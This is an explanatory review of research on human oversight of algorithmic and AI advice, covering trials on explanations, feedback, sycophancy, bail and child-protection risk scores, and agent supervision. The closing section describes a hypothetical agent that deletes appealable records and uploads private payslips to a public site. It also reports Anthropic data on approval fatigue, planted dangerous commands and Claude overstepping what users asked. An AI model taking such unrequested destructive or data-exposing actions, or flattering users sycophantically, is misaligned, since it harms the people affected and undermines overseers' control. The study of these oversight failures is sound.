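The arrangement needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. A bank with 1,000 applications would have to pay for hundreds of extra readings, while people given ordinary advice in the comparison had no second reader to help them. The arrangement also fails if people are hardly better than chance, as they were at spotting fake hotel reviews. The researchers tested it by combining answers that people had already given unaided, so nobody actually worked in this way. A real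 tiebreaker would know that the first reader and the AI had disagreed, and might read the case differently as a result.

### Showing how sure the system is

Showing a system's confidence should help people decide when to rely on it, if the system is more confident when it is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite their earlier finding that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. In the carbohydrate experiment, however, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference.

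Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words, which are harder to interpret than numbers. A loan officer who reads that an applicant is "more likely" to default than to repay can't tell whether the system means 51 or 95 per cent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested advice worded this way and found that people stayed close to their first estimate. How far they moved depended on how confident they were and whether the advice agreed with them. The results suggest that people don't treat such advice as evidence of a known strength. A number would remove the ambiguity, although the chest X-ray study showed that experts can misuse numbers too.

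General warnings are easier to produce than calibrated figures. Marusich and colleagues also describe a test by other researchers in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's reliance on a language model. Other interventions could reduce over-reliance, but people then took longer to decide.

Asking users how confident they feel is a poor safeguard, because AI advice can raise their self-confidence. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more self-confidence than those who did not receive it. A quarter of the plans they submitted after receiving advice were more than 80 per cent similar to the AI's text.

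### Explanations, with and without feedback

An explanation helps people reject badly reasoned advice only if they can check the reasons. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, but a paragraph on why a loan applicant will probably default is hard to check, because the loan officer would have to assess the whole file to know whether the paragraph gave each fact the right weight.

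People may not read an AI's explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants paid attention to explanations mainly when the AI surprised them. A loan officer who makes the same mistake as the model will probably skip the explanation that might have revealed it.

Fluent explanations can also make people follow bad advice. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong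 ones, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

Berger and colleagues think explanations fail because experiments rarely let people learn from them. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback, or told participants the right answer after they decided. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. The table compares people with AI to the better of people alone and AI alone, so a positive figure means the combination beat both.

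| Experiments | Number of results | Estimate (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |

Feedback plausibly helps people judge an AI's explanations. If they learn after each case whether the AI was right, they can discover which kinds of explanation tend to accompany its mistakes. Without feedback, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. In experiments without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback made a difference.

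The evidence for combining explanations with feedback is still weak. The interval for this combination includes zero, so these experiments don't establish that people and AI working together this way outperform both people alone and AI alone. The paper lists ten studies with feedback, and only four of them gave any participants explanations. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time.

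*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using the same procedure with and without feedback. With feedback, people gradually came to rely on helpful and unhelpful assistants to different degrees. Without it, their reliance did not change however many conversations they had. This supports the claim that people need feedback to learn how reliable an assistant is, although the two conditions were separate experiments. Learning which assistant to trust is also easier than learning which of one assistant's answers to trust.

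Explanations may not improve people's decisions even when they get feedback. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants learned after every case whether they had been right, yet those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only predictions. Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. If the explanations lacked that information, more feedback wouldn't help.

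The October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems at first to contradict the reanalysis. It found that experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains from AI (p = 0.002), with no condition about feedback. But it measured the gain over people alone, while Berger and colleagues compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. Suppose that people alone are right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent:

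| | People with AI | Compared with people alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | +8 | −12 |
| Explanation | 74% | +14 | −6 |

Explanations increase the gain over people alone here, but people and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone. This can happen even if explanations only make people more trusting of the AI. Following a stronger AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, moves people's accuracy toward the AI's but not above it. The negative estimate for explanations without feedback therefore doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse. The two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues, too, treat their finding as exploratory.

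A bank can't easily give its loan officers feedback, since loans take years to go bad. It could have them practise on old files whose outcomes it already knows, with the model's advice and explanations attached. The practice would take up working hours, and the old files would include only people to whom the bank had lent.

### Flagging a decision without recommending one

A system can also direct people's attention and leave the decision to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an attention signal, as opposed to an action signal, which recommends what to do. They compared the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, the software revealed the best move in some games, warned players only that the moment was important in others, and gave no help in the rest.

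Both signals led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the critical move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the critical move less but led to stronger play afterwards. An attention signal gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit of an action signal. Novices got less, presumably because a warning helps little if they can't find the right move.

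Poulidis and colleagues argue that players who received the move made later mistakes because they had stopped thinking and had trouble starting again. Another possible explanation is that the best move for a computer may lead to a position that only a computer can play well. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that chess advice assuming perfect follow-up moves can leave a person worse off than a more modest recommendation.

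The cause of the later chess mistakes matters for a bank. Loan applications don't depend on one another, so copying the model's answer on one doesn't make the next application itself any harder. The chess result therefore has little relevance to the bank if the mistakes came mostly from unfamiliar positions. But if they came from reduced effort, a loan officer who has copied ten recommendations may well misjudge the eleventh application.

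Attention signals also have drawbacks. Responding to them takes time, and Poulidis and colleagues accept that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead. The signals may also lead people to overlook whatever the system doesn't flag, as happened in the simulated flight task, and the system would usually not flag broken-leg cases.

### Agreement, challenge and questions

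Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can respond to a user's own opinion, so it may agree with her even when agreement isn't warranted. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the assistant is instructed to look for reasons why the user may be right, never contradict her, and back down if she objects.

If an AI system would agree with any answer, its agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a doctor is 70 per cent sure that a patient has a disease. If an independent system that is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with her, she can reasonably become about 90 per cent sure. If the system would have agreed with either answer, she should stay at 70 per cent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that, in practice, sycophancy makes people surer of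 themselves.

Designers who ask people to answer first can accidentally cause the AI to echo those answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors in one group pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not, so its second opinion partly echoed the doctor's. A hospital can easily prevent this by having the system record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

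The same chatbot also listed the points on which it and the doctor disagreed, and criticised both views. Afterwards, doctors who had answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. No group received the AI's opinion without the criticism, so the trial can't show whether the criticism helped.

A system can also prompt thought by asking a question before the user can accept its work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) with 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, some of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

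The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that examining assumptions was associated with less accurate reviews than answering no questions. Their conclusion that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most is therefore too strong. Participants found the combination of both exercises most helpful, but it did not significantly outperform the control.

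Conversation with an AI has mixed effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which conversing with an AI, rather than reading fixed explanations, helped people better judge when to rely on it, and other research in which conversation led people to follow the AI when it was wrong. A doctor who can ask why the AI ruled out a disease may uncover a bad reason, but may also get a fluent defence of a mistake.

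### Groups that use AI together

Hospital boards and credit committees often decide as a group, so members can challenge one another as well as the AI. There is little evidence on this. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 students, who worked either alone with AI or in groups of four. A simulated AI answered 13 of the puzzles (68 per cent) correctly.

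| Arrangement | Right before advice or discussion | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Group sees the AI's answer, then discusses | 58% | 79% |
| Group discusses, then sees the AI's answer | 50% | 75% |
| One person with AI | not given | 69% |

Groups finished with higher scores than the AI, but with only six groups the difference was not statistically significant. Individuals with AI did about as well as the AI alone. In the groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32, and the advice then cut them to 19.

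Groups that talked first followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, much like the veterinary radiologists who recorded a reading first. Natali and colleagues suspect that discussion hardened the groups' opinions. Those groups also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two minutes to discuss it, so lack of time may explain the result just as well. A group of four also costs four times as much to employ as one person. The experiment didn't test whether four people who each used the AI separately and then voted would have done as well.

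## Overriding algorithms in courts, hiring and welfare

Experiments on AI advice usually use tasks with a known right answer, and a participant who rejects good advice loses very little. A judge who rejects an algorithm's recommendation may send someone to jail, and may never find out whether she was right. Her court also has rules about what information she sees, how freely she can depart from the recommendation and who takes the blame afterwards.

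### How an override works

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large American city from October 2016 to March 2020. After an arrest, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The report also recommended release or detention, and listed facts that the scores ignored, such as homelessness and the details of the charge. A pretrial officer could recommend overriding the algorithm if a supervisor approved, and did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to ask for detention.

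Judges could override a recommendation without anyone's approval, although the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant joining by video from jail. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

Child protection agencies use scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado county where a team of about five social workers heard the full allegation, and one of them could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The team could ignore the score, but its members had to agree on a decision and kept shared notes of their discussion.

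Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool since 2016, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* that the highest scores there lead to an investigation by default. A worker who disagrees with a very high score must therefore step in to stop the investigation, whereas a Colorado team could decide not to start one. The Pulitzer Center reports that families in the county and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, which makes it hard for them to argue that a worker should have overridden one.

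These tools are much simpler than current AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed risk scores in criminal justice and found that most rely on old statistical methods. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. Six pretrial tools in the review gave a defendant who went on to commit misconduct a higher score than one who did not between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Officials therefore have many errors to correct, and their record with these scores may not carry over to stronger systems.

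### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides are hard to evaluate because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks face the same problem with loan applicants they refuse.

Visible outcomes can be misleading, as figures from a trial in Utah show. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined defendants whom the PSA would have recommended releasing, in cases where the judge did not see it. Within two years, 9.8 per cent of those released without bail faced a new arrest or citation, compared with 14.0 per cent of those required to pay cash bail. The judges may have spotted risks that the tool missed. But some defendants who couldn't pay spent part of that time in jail, where they couldn't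 be counted as reoffending, and losing a job while in jail may have made others more likely to offend later. The gap between the two groups could therefore understate or overstate how well the judges identified risky defendants.

Without knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, researchers can only consider the extremes. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have behaved badly. The share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

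One way round the problem is to show the score to judges in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what such a trial can reveal. Suppose that 2,000 defendants go before judges, who see a score for a random half of them:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 150 | 140 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 620 |
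| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Judges make an error when they release somebody who then offends, or when they set bail for somebody who would have behaved well without it. The first row counts errors of the first kind, but the last row doesn't show how many there were of the second. Because the two groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Judges with the score released 20 more of these people, so they must have set bail unnecessarily for 20 fewer. In total they made 30 fewer errors, although nobody knows how many errors either group contains.

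The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. In Utah, where judges worked from papers without a hearing, a defendant could not know whether the judge had seen a score.

### Two trials of the same score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data from a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in 75.5 per cent of cases compared with 69.9 per cent without it. It had no significant effect on either kind of error. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge, so it can't show how others would respond.

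The Utah trial is much larger, with 9,855 cases in four counties. The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into recommendations. The table shows the share of all cases in which judges and the tool disagreed.

| | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released, tool advised against it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
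| Judge set cash bail, tool advised release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

When they disagreed with the tool, the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient and the Utah judges were nearly always harsher. Among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, Utah judges released about 20 per cent when they couldn't see the recommendation and 28 per cent when they could. In most of their overrides, they demanded money from defendants the tool would have released without payment. If the tool was right about these defendants, the Utah judges' overrides were mostly too harsh, although people often defend human oversight as protection against harsh machines.

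Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the Wisconsin tool would have performed without a judge. This is harder to answer, because the tool would have released 159 people for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool, it would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also higher.

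This doesn't prove that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge, working without it, set bail in 25 per cent. Only 5 per cent of defendants in the trial were later arrested for violence, so anyone who sets bail more often will nearly always set it unnecessarily in more cases. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the tool's disadvantage.

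### Judges compared at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have committed misconduct if the court had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. Being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm therefore doesn't affect how a judge compares with it, and a judge does worse only if the people she releases commit more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released.

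To make the comparison, the researchers had to estimate how the low-scoring defendants whom judges had detained would have behaved if released. They used the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their misconduct rates were roughly what a court would see if it released all such people. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

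The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 per cent did better. Under a more cautious version of the method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share who did worse was still at least 87 per cent.

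The study also estimates that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Among defendants who were released, 15.9 per cent did so. A different extrapolation gave 13.5 per cent for all defendants, which would make the judges look even worse, but both estimates have margins of error of 2 points or more.

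These findings are compatible with those from Wisconsin, because a judge can make fewer errors than a tool with a badly chosen cut-off and still be worse at ranking defendants by risk. The single Wisconsin judge may also resemble the minority who beat the algorithm.

### Hiring managers who overrule a test

An older study of hiring reached a similar conclusion to the study of 62 judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) followed 15 firms with low-skilled service jobs as they introduced a test for applicants. In an early version of the paper, the sample covers 131 locations, which adopted the test at different times. Managers could override the test's recommendations. As with bail, nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

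The researchers compared managers who had similar pools of applicants and found that those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. If managers mostly overruled the test because they had useful information it didn't capture, those who did so more often should have made hires at least as good as other managers'. According to a summary of the study, relying on the test scores is a better way to identify workers who stay longer.

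The result suggests that a firm shouldn't take frequent overrides as a sign of good judgement. It doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, since a manager might reasonably hire somebody who will leave sooner but work harder. It also concerns a simple test that predates the current generation of AI.

### Child protection teams that did better with a score

The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from the Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned which households had a score available, in a trial covering 4,681 children. The tool was a fairly simple statistical model, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The chance ranged from less than 0.5 per cent at the lowest score to 48 per cent at the highest. Teams recorded looking at the score in at least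 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

Foster care depends partly on the agency's own decisions, so the researchers used hospital records to measure harm to children. Their index combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team had access to the score (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068).

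These results are encouraging but tentative. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial, but not the method for combining them. A simple count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13 per cent (p = 0.10). They found no significant change in later reports to the agency or in removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, roughly 30 per cent of those reported, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. The score mostly summarised the family's history with the agency and took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the team some of the work of piecing together that history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The discussion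 notes fit this explanation, and the gains were mostly in the more complicated cases.

A high score also doesn't mean that an investigation will help. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. Imai and colleagues make the same point about bail. A risk score predicts what will happen without an intervention, but some people would behave well, and others would offend, whatever the court did. Bail prevents crime only among people whose behaviour it improves, and it may make others more likely to offend. An official who departs from a score for this reason can still accept its forecast.

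Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the law did not allow a trial in which the tool decided alone.

In a newer trial, people did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, whereas they had shown no clear change in Colorado. Some of the fall might come from children no longer living at home, which wouldn't settle whether removing them was right.

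### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues found that the 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, for defendants with similar scores and records, so overriding it less often does not explain their better results. These judges also had no more experience. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the judges who beat the algorithm.

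The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other things they considered must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that those other considerations added noise to their decisions.

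The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that barely predict misconduct, such as an address in another state, and too little to warnings in the report, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, they placed much more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

Extra information alone therefore doesn't justify an override. Everyone in this court saw the same kind of report, and most judges would have done better ignoring its extra facts. The Colorado teams had a more reliable advantage because the allegation was new, obviously relevant and missing from every score, like the decisive fact in a broken-leg case.

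A court could try to identify its better judges and give them more discretion. A judge's record in the first half of her cases helped predict her record in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to classify each one reliably. Courts with fewer cases would find this even harder.

### Feedback and blame

The selective labels problem also prevents judges from learning. A judge may well hear about it if she releases somebody who commits a crime, but she never finds out when she has detained somebody harmless. She comes to fear releasing people without ever seeing the harm of detaining harmless ones.

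The feedback that judges do get can make their decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained many more low-risk defendants in other cases. The misconduct rate among the people they released did not detectably change, so the extra detentions had no apparent safety benefit.

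An algorithm's recommendation can change who is blamed for a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an account of bail in Kentucky, stresses that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges can't simply have been learning more about the defendant. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant later offends. If so, judges would be less tempted to override a lenient recommendation and would take a greater risk by overriding a harsh one.

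Making judges more accountable to the public doesn't clearly improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges had protected themselves from criticism without making better decisions.

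### Authority without time

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to decide what help each unemployed person could get. According to GISWatch, staff entered personal details and answers from a computer-based interview, and the system gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. The total put the person into one of three profiles. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2 per cent of people fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

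Counsellors had the authority to change a profile, but heavy workloads left them little practical freedom to use it. They could accept the computer's result immediately, whereas changing it meant finding out what the form had missed. The form gave them little help with this. For example, it offered only 22 fixed answers to a question about the main obstacle to finding work, so someone whose problem wasn't listed depended on the counsellor to ask further questions.

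Unemployed people couldn't easily make up for this, since profiling deprived them of a right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Staff accepted the results even though many thought poorly of the system. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted to change it. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the tool could use, and the government eventually scrapped the system.

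Low override rates can therefore mean that staff are too busy to disagree, and a manager who sees only the totals might mistake this for trust in the system. Staff don't always need more time per case, though. The Colorado teams also had only minutes for each family, but several people discussed every case, they had just heard the full allegation, and the score quickly summarised the family's history.

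### Overseers with biases of their own

Organisations often expect a human overseer to catch discrimination by an algorithm. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The participants, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some had a system designed to be fair, and others had a generic one that discriminated.

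The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. According to the European Commission's summary (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because people's own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

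The overseers would have found it nearly impossible to detect bias if they were looking at one case at a time. Even a fair system may recommend a man over a woman with similar qualifications, so a single recommendation seldom shows whether the system is biased. The bias appears only when somebody compares many recommendations, so a supervisor who watches the totals is better placed to notice it.

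Overrides can also introduce bias that wasn't in the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. When judges departed from its advice, defendants' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones. A judge may have good reasons to be lenient with somebody young, but it's hard to think of one for the racial difference.

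In Colorado, the score may have reduced a bias of this kind. When teams did not see the score, they investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, but the rates were similar when teams saw it. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The score may have given teams a reason to question impressions they would otherwise have acted on.

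## Supervising AI agents that take many actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions with tools. After a single instruction, it may search files, run programs and send emails for an hour. Its supervisor has to judge a stream of small actions, rather than one recommendation about a case as a judge or social worker does. A harmful action takes effect unless somebody or something stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, however capable it is. Much of that choice is about when the agent must involve a person.

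### Two harmful actions in 200

Suppose a bank asks an agent to tidy up its old loan files before a move to a new computer system. The agent writes a plan and then takes 200 actions, such as correcting an address or merging two copies of a record. Two of them do harm. At action 60 the agent permanently deletes a folder of refused applications. The plan listed the folder as out of date, but the applicants can still appeal. At action 150 the agent can't open some scanned payslips, so it uploads them to a public file-conversion website and exposes people's incomes.

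The bank could supervise the agent in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | Requests to her | Deletion (in the plan) | Upload (improvised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One command at a time | 200 | She can stop it | She can stop it |
| Approve the plan | A list of intended steps | 1 | She can stop it | Not in the plan |
| Set limits in advance | Only what the limits block | 0 | Goes through | Blocked |
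| Watch and interrupt | A running list of actions | 0 | Over before she reacts | Over before she reacts |

Plan approval gives her the best view of what the agent is trying to do. She can ask why the plan includes deleting refused applications, and strike out that step. But the agent came up with the upload only after something went wrong, so no plan could have included it.

A limit such as "send no files outside the bank" blocks the upload every time, even if nobody is watching. But the deletion goes through, because deleting old records is part of the job and nobody thought to restrict it. Limits prevent the kinds of harm somebody foresaw, and they also block some harmless actions, such as sending forms to the bank's own printing firm.

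Interruption works best on mistakes that build up. If an agent starts merging the records of different customers who share a name, a supervisor who is watching can stop it after five merges instead of fifty. Interruption does little about a single mistaken command that finishes in a second.

Requiring a person to approve each action is the only arrangement in which she could stop both harmful ones. But reviewing all 200 requests would take her 50 minutes at 15 seconds each, and she would have to notice the 2 harmful ones.

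### What people do with permission requests

Most public data on how people supervise AI agents come from the AI company Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. For a long time, Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

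A high approval rate doesn't prove that supervisors are inattentive, because even a perfect supervisor in the bank's example would approve 99 per cent of requests. To find out whether supervisors are reading the requests, researchers have to plant some that a careful reader would refuse.

A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

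Both harmful actions at the bank come after the fiftieth action overall. If the supervisor did as well as the testers did at that stage, and her chances of stopping each one were independent, she would have about a one in ten chance of stopping at least one. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a bank employee might well be more careful, but she would have to be far more careful for 200 approvals to be worth her time.

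Anthropic also tested the same commands on an automatic check called auto mode, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through.

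Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers from August 2026. The planted-command test is still fairly convincing, because every tester faced a command that should have been refused. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

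An automatic check also has trouble with actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't want them. In a small test by Anthropic on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent. It had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepted that the check is arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action oneself, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

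People treat plans very differently. Claude Code can present its whole plan before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, which suggests that they read them. But many of the rejections may come from users who would just prefer another approach, and the figure doesn't measure how often a user would spot a dangerous step in a long plan. Nobody appears to have tested this by planting such a step.

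### Inattention or a change of method?

Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed.

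That reading is plausible. Programmers can often let an agent work uninterrupted and lose little, because they can run the finished code to see whether it works. Between August and December 2025, interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain part of both changes.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching closely. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request. Once she turns the requests off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions should increase even if she pays less attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And the people who reach 750 sessions may have been comfortable with the agent from the start.

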